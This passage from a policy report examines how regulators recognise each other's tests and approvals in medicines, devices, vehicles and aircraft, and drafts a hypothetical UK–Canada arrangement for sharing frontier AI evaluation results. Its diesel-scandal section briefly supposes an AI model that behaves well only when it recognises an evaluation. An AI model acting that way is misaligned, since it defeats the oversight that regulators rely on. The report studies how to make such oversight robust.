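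#### Cost, delay and old versions

According to Patel, evaluations take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Delays were already a complaint in 2006. Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006) reports that a manager at Cisco, a network equipment maker, suggested that year that evaluations should take no more than six months but that 10 to 18 months was common. Agencies often found that only older versions of a product were certified.

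If a vendor releases a new version every three months and an evaluation takes a year, the certified version is four releases out of date when the certificate arrives. Patel stresses that a certificate covers one version in one configuration. A customer who installs the next version, or switches on a feature that the evaluators switched off, is using an uncertified product. Since June 2019 the CCRA has archived certificates after five years, but this does little for a product that changes every quarter.

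The list of profiles also lags behind the market. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports a late-2021 survey of organisations, most of them operating in Australia. About 46% of those who answered the question agreed that missing profiles made certification difficult. One respondent complained that there was no method for products that deliver some of their security from the cloud. The CCRA's technical community for cloud products published its first guidance in February 2024.

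It is harder to say whether certificates make products safer. Patel lists serious flaws that researchers found in products certified at high levels, and a certified card reader that attackers defeated with a small hole and a paperclip. These cases prove that a certified product can be insecure, but certifiers never claimed otherwise, and a fair test would compare certified products with similar uncertified ones. Critics also point out that the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. The US government's audit office, GAO, complained in *Information Assurance* (2006) that the American programme had no performance measures to show its effect. MAD's effect is easier to measure because its purpose is to save tests, which can be counted.

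### Singapore's cybersecurity labels

Singapore runs a lighter scheme for consumer devices such as smart cameras and baby monitors. Its Cyber Security Agency has issued labels at four levels since 2020. For the first two levels, the manufacturer declares that it meets requirements such as avoiding a shared default password and designing the product securely. A laboratory examines the software for the third level and tries to break into the device for the fourth. A label is valid for as long as the manufacturer provides security updates, up to three years.

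Singapore has agreed with individual countries to recognise each other's labels, beginning with Finland in 2021 and Germany in 2022. A Finnish label counts as Singapore's third level and a German one as its second, so a German manufacturer that wants the fourth level still needs the laboratory tests. The countries could keep their own labels because they only had to agree which level each foreign label matched.

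This works quickly for cheap devices, where a mistake by one manufacturer does limited harm. It would be a poor way to recognise a claim that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon, because the lower levels depend largely on the manufacturer's word. The ten members of the Network would also need 45 agreements to cover every pair.

### Do AI evaluations meet the same conditions?

MAD and the CB scheme work well because they have stable test methods and inspected laboratories, and because each commits its members to something narrow. The Common Criteria members moved closer to this model in 2014 by requiring common tests.

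AI evaluations do not yet have a stable test method, except for simple automated tests like the maths problems in the Network's pilot. For agents, evaluators have not even agreed on how to count cheating. Chemical test methods change too, and the OECD published about 45 new guidelines and 51 updated ones in roughly a decade. But a developer can train a model on the test, which a company cannot do with a pesticide. A hosted model may also change within a month, while a pesticide's composition stays the same from year to year. This makes the model much more like the software in a Common Criteria evaluation, and Patel lists AI components and continuous updates among the unsolved problems for the Common Criteria.

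**Inspected laboratories.** AI evaluators do not meet this condition either. Some are government institutes, and some private evaluators publish their methods, but there is no system in which inspectors visit them and report to foreign regulators. This gap looks easier to close than the first. A GLP inspector can check that the plan came before the study and that the raw data match the report without knowing whether the chemical is dangerous. Inspectors could check an AI evaluator's plans and logs in the same way, even while scientists still disagree about how best to test hacking skill.

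Regulators could meet the condition of a narrow scope now, because it depends on what they choose to promise. They could agree to accept the score and logs from one named automated test on one identified version of a model, and each decide what the score means. A promise to recognise another country's finding that a model is "safe" would repeat the mistake that the Common Criteria members spent years correcting. The narrow agreement would save only a little repeated work at first, since it leaves out most of the tests that regulators care about, but it would let them find out whether they can rely on each other before anything serious depends on it.

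## How other industries accept foreign inspections and approvals

A regulator that accepts foreign test data still decides for itself what the data mean. For medicines, medical devices, vehicles and aircraft, some regulators also rely on a foreign authority's judgement that a factory is well run or a design is safe. The EU and the US took 21 years to make this work for medicines factories. Switzerland lost a working scheme for medical devices because of a wider dispute with the EU. Cars with illegal emissions and an aircraft with a fatal design flaw reached many countries that had relied on another authority's approval.

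### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The 1998 *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States has a general framework and six sectoral annexes, whose outcomes differed widely.

| Annex | What each side would accept | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Tests and certificates from approved bodies | Came into use |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Tests and certificates from approved bodies | Came into use |
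| Recreational craft | Tests and certificates from approved bodies | Came into use |
| Electrical safety | Tests and certificates from approved bodies | Stalled |
| Medicines | Reports of factory inspections | Stalled until 2017 |
| Medical devices | Reports on manufacturers' quality systems, and some product evaluations | Never fully came into use |

The annexes that worked required only a small change in how regulators operated. The US telecommunications regulator was already preparing to let private American firms certify equipment, so it could let European firms certify it to the same American rules. The electrical safety annex stalled because the US workplace safety agency insisted on assessing each European laboratory itself, as it does American ones, so a European government's approval of a laboratory saved little.

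The medicines and devices annexes required more. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspects factories itself, but its rule in the Federal Register (1998) confirms that both annexes covered inspection reports. To use a French report, the FDA would have to trust the French inspectors' judgement as well as their measurements, and it would have to establish that trust again for every other member state.

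### Medicines inspections, 1998 to 2026

Inspectors check that medicines factories follow good manufacturing practice, which includes clean equipment, correct ingredients and honest records. The EU and the United States never fully implemented their 1998 annex on these inspections, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The FDA had a three-year transition period to decide which European inspectorates were equivalent to its own, but almost two decades later it had not recognised any.

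In 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to rely on foreign inspections. From May 2014, American and European teams audited each other's supervisory systems, as the consultancy CAI describes in *EU & US MRA Fully Operational*. European inspectorates already audited one another, so FDA staff could watch those audits and then review each country's laws, procedures and inspection reports. The European side had only the FDA to assess, and in June 2017 it confirmed that the agency had the capability, capacity and procedures to inspect at a level equivalent to the EU's.

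The revised annex took effect on 1 November 2017, when the FDA recognised the inspectorates of the first eight EU member states. EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* called this unprecedented, because the FDA had never before recognised another country's inspectorate. By the end of 2018, the FDA had recognised 20. It recognised Germany's on 26 June 2019 and Slovakia's, the last of the 28, on 11 July, four days before the deadline.

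Recognizing national inspectorates one at a time was probably the most useful change. The FDA could rely on Italian inspectors while it was still assessing Polish ones, and a weak inspectorate delayed only its own recognition.

The agreement has also grown gradually. The two sides began with ordinary human medicines and left vaccines and products made from human plasma for later. They added veterinary medicines in May 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the European authorities for those in May 2026. Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other countries. If the FDA has recently inspected a factory in India, for example, a European authority can read the report and postpone its own visit.

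EMA does not say how many inspections the agreement has saved. A simple before-and-after count would be misleading because the pandemic stopped many inspections soon after the agreement became fully operational. Under the agreement, European importers have also not had to retest batches of human medicines made and tested in the US since July 2019. Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, explains in *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019) that a qualified person must still certify each batch.

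Suppose an American factory ships 40 batches a year to Europe and European regulators would otherwise inspect it every three years. Over three years, the agreement saves one inspection and 120 rounds of batch tests. Regulators benefit from the saved inspection, while companies benefit mainly from the saved tests.

Both sides kept the right to inspect factories in the other's territory, though they expect to use it only in exceptional cases. This right works as a safeguard clause, a provision that lets a receiving regulator refuse or suspend recognition when it sees a risk.

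### One audit for five medical device regulators

Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share the Medical Device Single Audit Program. An approved private auditor visits the manufacturer once and checks it against the international quality standard ISO 13485 and the rules of each country where it sells. The five authorities piloted the programme from 2014 to 2016, according to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*.

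The auditor decides whether the manufacturer earns a certificate, but each authority decides what to do with the report. FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) sets out the differences:

| Authority | How it uses the audit | What it keeps for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | As evidence when it decides whether a device may be sold | Considers only audits that covered Australian rules |
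| Brazil | Can replace its own inspection for higher-risk devices | Inspects again if the manufacturer failed its last Brazilian inspection |
| Canada | Requires the certificate for a licence, except for the lowest-risk devices | The licence decision |
| Japan | Can waive a site visit and much of the paperwork | Visits if the report raises doubts, and handles some products separately, such as those made from human or animal tissue |
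| United States | Replaces routine inspections | Investigates suspected problems, and inspects makers of devices that contain drugs |

The programme standardises the audit visit, but each regulator decides how to respond to the findings. If an auditor finds that a company handles complaints badly, Brazil could suspend a product while Australia asks for more evidence, and neither would have broken the arrangement. Auditors grade each fault from 1 to 5, which lets each regulator set its own threshold for acting. South Korea, an affiliate of the programme, normally reviews the audit report instead of visiting the site, but it does visit if the auditor found one fault of grade 5 or two of grade 4.

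Ishibashi (2026), in *Using MDSAP in reliance*, counted 31,426 MDSAP audits in 82 countries between January 2018 and May 2025. FDA slides published with Ishibashi's report 7,646 active sites. Participating firms supplied 37% of the device shipments that US customs recorded in 2025, and 59% of those in the highest-risk class. These figures measure how widely firms use the audits, but not how many inspections the audits replaced.

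South Korea published a better measure in the same slides. Manufacturers gave it 54 audit reports or certificates in 2025, and it waived 40 initial site inspections as a result. In a 2024 Japanese survey, at least two thirds of respondents saw a cost benefit, and at least two thirds had reduced their on-site audits. The survey covered firms that had chosen to take part, so it probably overstates the programme's benefits.

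Manufacturers choose and pay their auditors, which is an obvious weakness. The regulators therefore assess every auditing organisation on a four-year cycle, starting with its offices and procedures. They also send their own staff to observe real audits. The observers may not help the auditors, and they judge the audit, not the manufacturer.

Regulators can observe only a small share of audits. The 15 auditing organisations carry out roughly 4,200 audits a year between them, so if regulators watched one a year from each organisation, they would see about one in 280. Auditors may also take more care when they know a regulator is watching. It is therefore important that regulators also read ordinary audit reports, which may be a better way to notice an auditor who never finds anything serious.

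### How Switzerland lost recognition for medical devices

Until 26 May 2021, Switzerland and the EU recognised each other's certificates for medical devices under a 1999 agreement. A Swiss certifier could approve a heart valve for sale throughout the EU, and a German certifier could approve one for Switzerland.

On that day a new EU regulation on devices replaced the old rules, so the agreement had to be updated to refer to it. Switzerland had already written the new requirements into its own law, so the technical work was no obstacle, according to Casus Consulting's *Swexit Update*. But the Commission would not agree to a full update unless Switzerland signed a much broader treaty on how it would adopt new EU law and settle disputes. The Swiss government rejected that treaty on the day the recognition lapsed, partly because of concerns about wage protection and state aid.

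In its *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021), the European Commission defended the link as "fundamentally a level playing field issue", arguing that Swiss firms had access to the single market and should therefore follow its rules as they changed. That is a reasonable position on trade, but it has nothing to do with whether Swiss certifiers could assess a heart valve, which nobody had questioned.

The EU stopped accepting even existing Swiss certificates, and Swiss manufacturers had to appoint a representative inside the EU, while Switzerland continued to accept existing European certificates. The EU had offered a transition for existing certificates until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides did not agree on it in time. Patients also stood to lose, because joint surveillance of devices depended on an updated agreement, as Swissmedic's *New regulations applicable to medical devices as of 26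 May 2021* (2021) explained. Recognition of diagnostic tests lapsed in the same way a year later, according to Swiss Medtech's *Notice from the European Commission*.

More than five years later, the scheme has still not resumed. Negotiators finished a new package in December 2024, and the two presidents signed it on 2 March 2026. The European Parliament approved it on 25 November by 584 votes to 13, according to Le News' *European Parliament approves new deal with Switzerland* (2026). The lower house of the Swiss parliament has yet to vote, and a referendum is likely.

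The new package includes a procedure for adding later EU rules to the agreements. If the two sides disagree, they can go to an arbitration tribunal, which must ask the EU's Court of Justice about points of EU law, according to Libnanews' *EU–Switzerland* (2026). This should make another lapse less likely, though Switzerland could still refuse a new rule. A simpler protection would have been a term in the original agreement that kept existing certificates valid for a fixed period, regardless of political developments.

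### Vehicles and the diesel scandal

More than 50 countries and the EU belong to a 1958 UN agreement on vehicle approvals. A manufacturer takes a new headlamp or braking system to one national authority, which has it tested against a UN regulation. If the part passes, the authority issues an approval, and the manufacturer marks the part with a code for the approving country (E1 for Germany, for example). Every other member that applies the same regulation must accept the approval. The approving authority must also check that the factory keeps making the part as approved.

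The United States has not joined the agreement on recognising vehicle approvals because it has no equivalent approval to exchange. Under a 1966 law, manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet American safety standards. The road safety regulator buys cars from dealers, tests some of them and orders recalls when they fail. Accepting a German approval in place of the manufacturer's certificate would change who is legally responsible. In 1998 the US joined a separate agreement, under which countries write common technical rules but do not recognise each other's approvals.

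Emissions are an exception, since the US Environmental Protection Agency certifies engines before sale. Both systems therefore relied on an official test in advance, and Volkswagen deceived both. Its software recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. In 2014, West Virginia University published suspicious results from road tests commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

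Mutual recognition let one authority's approval open the whole European market, but it was not to blame, because the cars would have passed the same laboratory test in all 28 member states. The researchers caught Volkswagen because they ran a different test. Similarly, repeating the same evaluation in several countries would not expose an AI model that behaves well only when it recognises that evaluation.

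Recognition made the problem harder to correct because, in the EU, only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval. In 2016 German officials found that some Fiat models reduced their pollution controls after about 22 minutes, when the official test lasted about 20. Italy, which had approved the cars, rejected the complaint. Germany could ask the Commission to mediate but could not cancel the Italian approval. Manufacturers could also choose which authority to approach and paid it for the work, which gave authorities a reason not to seem difficult.

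Since September 2020, EU rules have required member states to test a minimum number of cars already on the market, including cars that other countries approved. The Commission can also run its own tests, order recalls throughout the EU and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. European authorities still recognise each other's approvals, but they no longer leave all later checks to the country that issued them.

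### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The American and European aviation regulators depend on each other even more heavily. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an American design, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates it. EASA concentrates on new features and on areas where European rules differ, and accepts the FAA's findings on the rest. The FAA does the same for Airbus designs that EASA has certified.

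Both agencies cleared the 737 MAX in March 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings led to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that Boeing had never evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the documents sent to the FAA.

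The FAA had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees, so EASA was relying on the manufacturer for that work. A receiving regulator may likewise think it has delegated to a foreign government when it has delegated to the company. For example, if the originating regulator examines 30% of the documents itself and the receiving regulator picks 10% at random, 63% will go unread by either regulator (0.7 × 0.9).

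After the second crash, other authorities stopped waiting for the FAA:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 March 2019 | The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashes |
| 11 March 2019 | China and Indonesia ground the MAX; the FAA tells other authorities that it is airworthy |
| 12 March 2019 | Singapore, Australia, the UK and the EU ground it |
| 13 March 2019 | Canada and the US ground it |
| 18 November 2020 | The US lets it fly again |
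| January 2021 | Canada and the EU let it fly again |

The FAA defended itself by saying it had no evidence connecting the two accidents until satellite and other data arrived on 13 March. Other regulators acted because two crashes of a new aircraft within five months looked alike. With hundreds of passengers on each flight, that was enough reason to ground the aircraft, and regulators would have had to wait if they first needed to prove the FAA wrong.

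EASA then insisted on approving Boeing's changes itself rather than leaving the repair to the FAA, and it reviewed the flight controls well beyond MCAS. It also wanted the accidents to be sufficiently understood and crews to be adequately trained. Its pilots flew their own tests in September 2020. About ten weeks after the FAA, EASA reached much the same overall result, with some differences. For example, it explicitly allowed crews to silence a distracting false stall warning and temporarily banned one kind of high-precision landing approach.

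The agreement remained in force, but EASA has since looked more closely at critical parts of American designs, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of manufacturers' staff. The extra checks take time, but much less than certifying every foreign aircraft from the beginning.

### What recognition does to trade

Governments usually justify recognition agreements by their effect on trade. The Swiss government pointed out that about 73% of the country's exports to the EU would fall under the renewed agreement on conformity assessment, according to Le News' *Swiss government submits EU agreements package to parliament* (2026). This figure does not measure how much of that trade would be lost without the agreement, since most exporters could pay for a second certificate.

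To estimate the effect, economists use gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from their size, distance and other characteristics. A simplified version is:

ln(*trade*) = β × *agreement* + *other factors*

The variable *agreement* is 1 if the two countries recognise each other's assessments and 0 if they don't. If β were 0.2, an invented figure, an agreement would be associated with about 22% more trade, because *e*^0.2 ≈ 1.22. But countries tend to sign agreements with partners they already trade with heavily, so a model that doesn't account for this will overstate the agreement's effect by including trade that would have happened anyway.

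*Trade Effects of Regional Standards Liberalization* (Baller, 2007) found that recognition agreements made firms more likely to export to a partner country and increased the volume of trade. *Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2008) also found that recognition generally promotes trade, but that when an agreement covers only goods made in member countries, members trade more with each other at the expense of imports from everyone else.

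Suppose a Kenyan firm has a device tested in Germany. If the EU and the US recognise each other's tests for all products, the firm can use the German report in both markets. If the agreement covers only European and American products, the firm must pay for a second test, while its German competitor does not. Chen and Mattoo found that harmonised rules may also reduce excluded countries' exports, especially where the common standard is stricter than the one it replaced.

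These results transfer poorly to frontier AI. Few countries export frontier models, so most countries left out of an agreement would lose access to evidence about models their people already use, and trade statistics would not show that loss.

### Conditions for relying on a foreign judgement

Building confidence took about five years in the two most successful cases. The medicines regulators started auditing each other in May 2014 and finished in July 2019. Device regulators set up a working group for the single audit in 2012 and completed the pilot at the end of 2016. Confidence in one area did not automatically transfer to another. The FDA had recognised every EU member state's inspectors for human medicines by 2019, but spent another three years assessing those states' authorities for veterinary products. A regulator that trusts a foreign institute's tests of hacking skill should expect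 to repeat at least part of the process for tests of biological knowledge.

The authorities also need comparable legal powers. An inspector who can enter a factory and demand its records produces different evidence from one who sees only what the company offers. Common rules make inspections easier to compare. According to Chen (2026), a trade guide, the FDA adopted ISO 13485 as the basis of its device quality rules in February 2026, so American requirements are now closer to the standard at the centre of the single audit. National law must also give shared decisions legal effect. The Australian Government (2025) defined an acceptable auditor as one that the programme's joint council has recognised or authorised, so it does not have to approve each auditor separately.

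A certificate records what the inspector found on one visit, so the authorities must keep telling each other about later problems. In the device programme, an auditor who finds a serious problem, such as a threat to public health or evidence of fraud, must notify the regulators within five working days. Brazil uses these notices to open an investigation, and may suspend the product or send its own inspectors. The FDA can also ask an auditor to follow up if a whistleblower contacts the agency about a participating manufacturer.

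Finally, a receiving regulator must be free to stop relying on its partner. The American rules that implement the 1998 agreement, in *Title 21* of the Code of Federal Regulations, have separate sections on preserving each side's regulatory authority and on suspending recognition. A regulator can ground an aircraft for a few days with legal authority alone, but it needs engineers, test pilots and access to the design to decide whether the aircraft can fly again. EASA had all of these because it had never stopped doing some of the work itself. A country that closes its own testing team to save money may keep the right to reject a foreign approval but lose the ability to replace it with its own assessment.

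## Drafting an arrangement to recognise AI evaluations

Regulators who want to rely on foreign evaluations of AI models have many precedents to copy but few laws written for that purpose. Trade rules encourage governments to accept foreign test results in general. The EU's AI Act lets foreign bodies certify some AI systems for the European market, but it provides no certificate for frontier models.

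### What the law permits

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers conformity assessment, which is any procedure for showing that a product, process or body meets stated requirements. Article 6.1 requires members to accept the results of each other's assessments "whenever possible", even if their procedures differ, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. A member may first ask for proof that the foreign laboratory is competent. A regulator with honest doubts about a foreign AI test can therefore refuse to accept its results.

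It is also unclear how much of the agreement applies to AI models, because it covers products, not services. A robot with a model inside is a product, but a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. Under Article VII of the WTO's services agreement, a member may, but need not, recognise licences or certifications from a particular country. If it does, it must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to negotiate inclusion. If that article applies to AI evaluations, two countries that recognise each other's evaluations could not refuse to negotiate with other interested members.

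Article 39 of the AI Act lets the EU authorise certifiers in another country if that country has an agreement with the EU and the certifiers meet the European requirements or equivalent ones. The EU's trade deal with Canada already has a protocol on accepting each other's certifiers, but it lists categories such as toys and machinery, not AI systems. Article 39 also has a limited effect because the providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance.

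General-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act. Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk. Under Article 92, the AI Office can also run its own evaluations, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the developer's information is insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Act does not assign any outside body to certify these models.

| What a Canadian body has assessed | What it can issue | What the EU could do with it |
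|---|---|---|
| AI in a medical device | A certificate, if an agreement covers it | Accept the certificate under Article 39 |
| A recruitment system | Usually nothing, because the provider checks itself | Read any test report as evidence |
| A frontier model | A test report | Read it as evidence and decide whether to run its own tests |

For frontier models, regulators can share only evidence. Article 78 allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement, so the AI Office could receive a full Canadian report, but it would not have to rely on it.

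### What to accept, and from whom

Suppose Britain and Canada draft an arrangement. Canada could accept British data (the scores and logs), the British team's full report, with its interpretation, or a British verdict that a model is safe enough to release. Accepting a verdict would save Canada the most work, but Canada would also be accepting Britain's tolerance for risk. Data are useful only if Canada has staff who can interpret them, but they seem the better place to start, since the Common Criteria members promised to accept more from each other and then had to scale back.

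If Canada agrees only to "take British data into account", it can read a British test report and then order the same test again. It could instead adopt the rule used for chemicals and promise never to make a developer repeat a test solely because it took place in Britain.

The two countries then have to choose which risks to cover. Officials care about biological weapons at least as much as hacking, but tests of biological knowledge can involve secrets that one government won't show another. An automated hacking test is easier to share because a program can check whether the break-in worked. If each risk had its own annex, the hacking annex could take effect while negotiators argue about the rest.

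Limiting the arrangement to the two government institutes would keep it simple and stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. It would also waste the expertise of private evaluators, and the institutes may not have enough staff. As a compromise, each government could publish a list of evaluators it vouches for, which the other could challenge within, say, 60 days.

The annex would have to set its own rules on attempts, cheating and time limits. The Network's guidance of July 2026 would otherwise be the obvious text to cite on method, but it excludes tests of agents, and a model that breaks into websites by itself is an agent. Strict rules would make scores easier to compare but leave evaluators less room to improve their methods. The annex could fix the scoring and require evaluators to record everything else.

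### Records, secrecy and repeat tests

The receiving regulator needs some access to the logs to check the grading. Reading them at the originating institute limits leaks, but visits are expensive for a distant country and hard to arrange in an emergency.

The most useful public model for a confidentiality clause is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). Each side treats what it receives as confidential, subject to its own laws. If it intends to disclose any of this material, it will "seek to provide reasonable notice" and tell the recipient that the material is confidential. The memorandum does not authorise the exchange of classified information.

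That is adequate for research but too weak for a file of working attacks. A developer would want a veto, or at least a firm notice period, before anyone beyond the named readers sees the file. Canada could ease the developer's fear of enforcement by agreeing not to use the file for fines, while keeping the right to use it for urgent safety orders. However, a regulator should hesitate to ignore evidence of a serious breach.

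Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States, according to the Cabinet Office. These channels are secure, but Japan, Kenya and the EU are outside the alliance. A regulator may also struggle to defend a public decision when the main evidence is secret.

An unlimited right to repeat tests would eliminate most of the savings, but without any such right the receiving regulator would have to take the results on trust. Canada could repeat one British test in five, chosen at random, plus any test it has specific reason to doubt. If five British reports had serious faults that a repeat would expose, the random checks alone would have a 67% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.8⁵). Canada should pay for the repeats, to discourage frivolous ones.

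### Suspension, liability and new members

A safeguard clause has to let a regulator act quickly without letting politicians use recognition as political leverage, as happened with Swiss medical devices. Canada could suspend its reliance on a result immediately, provided it gives technical reasons within 14 days. The suspension would cover only the result or evaluator in question. The text should also rule out unrelated trade disputes as grounds for suspension.

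Liability is harder to settle. Suppose the British team misses a dangerous ability in a model, Canada relies on the report, and attackers then use the model against a Canadian hospital. If Britain had to pay, it would probably stop sharing reports. A fairer rule would make each regulator liable for its own decisions and evaluators liable for fraud and gross negligence. The hospital would still be in a poor position, since its best claim may be against a developer in another country.

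The Australia–Canada memorandum avoids the problem by creating no legally binding rights. The two sides settle disputes by consultation, and either can leave with six months' notice. Departments can sign such a text quickly, but a developer cannot hold them to it. To make its promise binding, Canada would need a law, much as the FDA needed Congress to give it explicit power to rely on foreign inspections.

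Finally, the founders must decide who may join. Every new recipient makes leaks more likely and adds another view on how to amend the annexes. But closing membership would exclude the countries that most need the evidence, and it might breach the WTO's services rules. The Common Criteria separates members that issue certificates from members that only accept them, and the same division would work here. Kenya, for example, could join as a recipient first and have other members assess its evaluators later.

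### One hacking test, clause by clause

The British team's test of Alder 2 shows how these clauses would work together. Alder 2 broke into 21 of 60 simulated web applications with its filters off and one attempt per task. In this example, the British government sends the file to the Canadian regulator in April 2027 under an invented arrangement.

| Clause | What Britain and Canada agreed | What happens to the Alder 2 file |
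|---|---|---|
| What they accept | Scores and logs, but not conclusions | Canada accepts the score of 35% and ignores the British team's opinion of it |
| Risks | Automated hacking tests | The test qualifies; biology results in the same file count only as information |
| Evaluators | Those on either government's list | Britain listed the team in January, and Canada did not object |
| Method | A plan written in advance, private tasks, separate tasks for tuning, full logs | The plan predates the test, and the team tuned its prompts on 140 other tasks |
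| Records | The receiving regulator inspects a sample it chooses | Canada picks 20 tasks at random and agrees with every grade |
| Confidentiality | Named readers, in a secure room | Two Canadian officials read the successful attacks in London and take no copies |
| Repeat tests | One in five at random, and any where there is specific doubt | Canada doubts that one attempt is enough and pays for a run with five per task |
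| Safeguard | Immediate suspension, with reasons in 14 days | Canada has no reason to use it |
| Liability | Each regulator answers for its own decision | If the developer sues over a Canadian order, Canada defends it |
| New members | Others may join as recipients | Kenya, which joined in March, gets the summary and can ask to see more |

In the new run, Alder 2 solves 33 of the 60 tasks (55%) at least once in five attempts. This does not contradict the British score, because the British team measured something else. Both countries can now see how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts.

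### The same score, two decisions

Suppose British rules require extra safeguards when a model succeeds on at least 50% of these tasks in one attempt, while Canadian rules require them at 30%. Canada may have chosen the lower figure because it has many small water companies with old software and no security staff.

Alder 2's score of 35% is below the British limit, so Britain lets the developer sell the model as it is. In Canada the developer must first verify the identity of any customer who wants help with hacking.

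The British decision is the more secure of the two. The 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 48%, which is entirely below the British limit but includes the Canadian one. Alder 2's true success rate could be below 30%. Canadian rules therefore need to state whether the regulator acts on the best estimate or only when the whole interval is above the limit. To meet the stricter condition with a score of 35%, the test would need about 320 tasks:

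*n* = 1.96² × 0.30 × 0.70 / (0.35 − 0.30)² ≈ 323

A test that is large enough for the country that ran it can thus be too small for the country that receives the results. The annex on method should give each member's limits, so that evaluators can choose enough tasks to reach a conclusion in both countries.

Canada's extra run produced a result of 55%, which does not breach the British limit because that limit applies to single attempts. But attackers can usually try again, so Britain may have chosen the wrong thing to limit.

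### How far governments have gone

No two governments have published anything like this arrangement. Britain and Canada came closest with their partnership of October 2026, but the "appropriate AI security practices" they want to recognise could cover only how a company protects its models, and not test results. The two countries will also explore staff exchanges, which could help each institute judge the quality of the other's work.

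Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in May 2026. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists its aims as sharing information on risks and testing, conducting joint research and supporting the Network. The memorandum also provides for staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, so it had few results for Britain to recognise.

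Under the March memorandum between Australia and Canada, the two departments had 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to write a workplan. Each of the three countries now has an agreement with the other two, and they already share intelligence. They would be sensible candidates for a trial of recognising each other's evaluations, although the published terms do not commit them to one.

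A much larger group has backed a more ambitious proposal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched on 21 September 2026. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. It also calls on UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call.

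The Call had 22 endorsers at its launch, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the endorsers. The Call is not binding and leaves the thresholds and the institution's powers to later negotiations. In the Paris Call that followed in November, signatories gave existing networks the job of making results more comparable, and named the International Network in particular.

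### Washington and Beijing

Neither of the two countries that matter most has offered to recognise foreign evaluations. The United States takes part in the Network, but its testing centre wants practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

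American control over access is a bigger obstacle than these aims. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic then shut both down for everyone (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days. Taken literally, the order would also have covered staff at foreign institutes, so a British or Canadian right to repeat a test would have been unusable without an American licence. Rasser notes that the order's legal basis was shaky because it is unsettled whether using a model on an American server counts as an export.

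Policy has since softened a little. In October the administration dropped its September request about Britain's institute, according to a newspaper report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A new federal task force has also said that developers must report security incidents. But Lee and Hedlin point out that the task force is not a regulator and that no federal law specifically requires such reports. Rasser proposes a statutory AI security review agency with "a path toward allied mutual recognition". Such an agency would at least give foreign regulators a partner with defined powers.

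China has the opposite problem. Its government already reviews AI services before deployment and has wide authority over companies, but Lee and Hedlin say it has no central testing body and divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. It is unclear which of them could vouch for a Chinese evaluation abroad. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, China has approved no American models for use, and American agencies including the Defense Department ban Chinese models from government systems. A country has little need to recognise a foreign evaluation of a model it won't admit. The two presidents' apparent agreement to notify each other of AI incidents is therefore a more realistic start than recognition.

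### Larger proposals

Some researchers would rather certify countries than accept individual tests. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that would check whether each state's oversight of AI meets minimum standards. Member states could ban imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The idea borrows from aviation, where an international body audits how well each state supervises its airlines.

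In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes an arrangement in which states without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that this is enforceable because one to three companies control many steps in the chip supply chain, whereas each item under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield acknowledges that the leverage would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with far less computing power.

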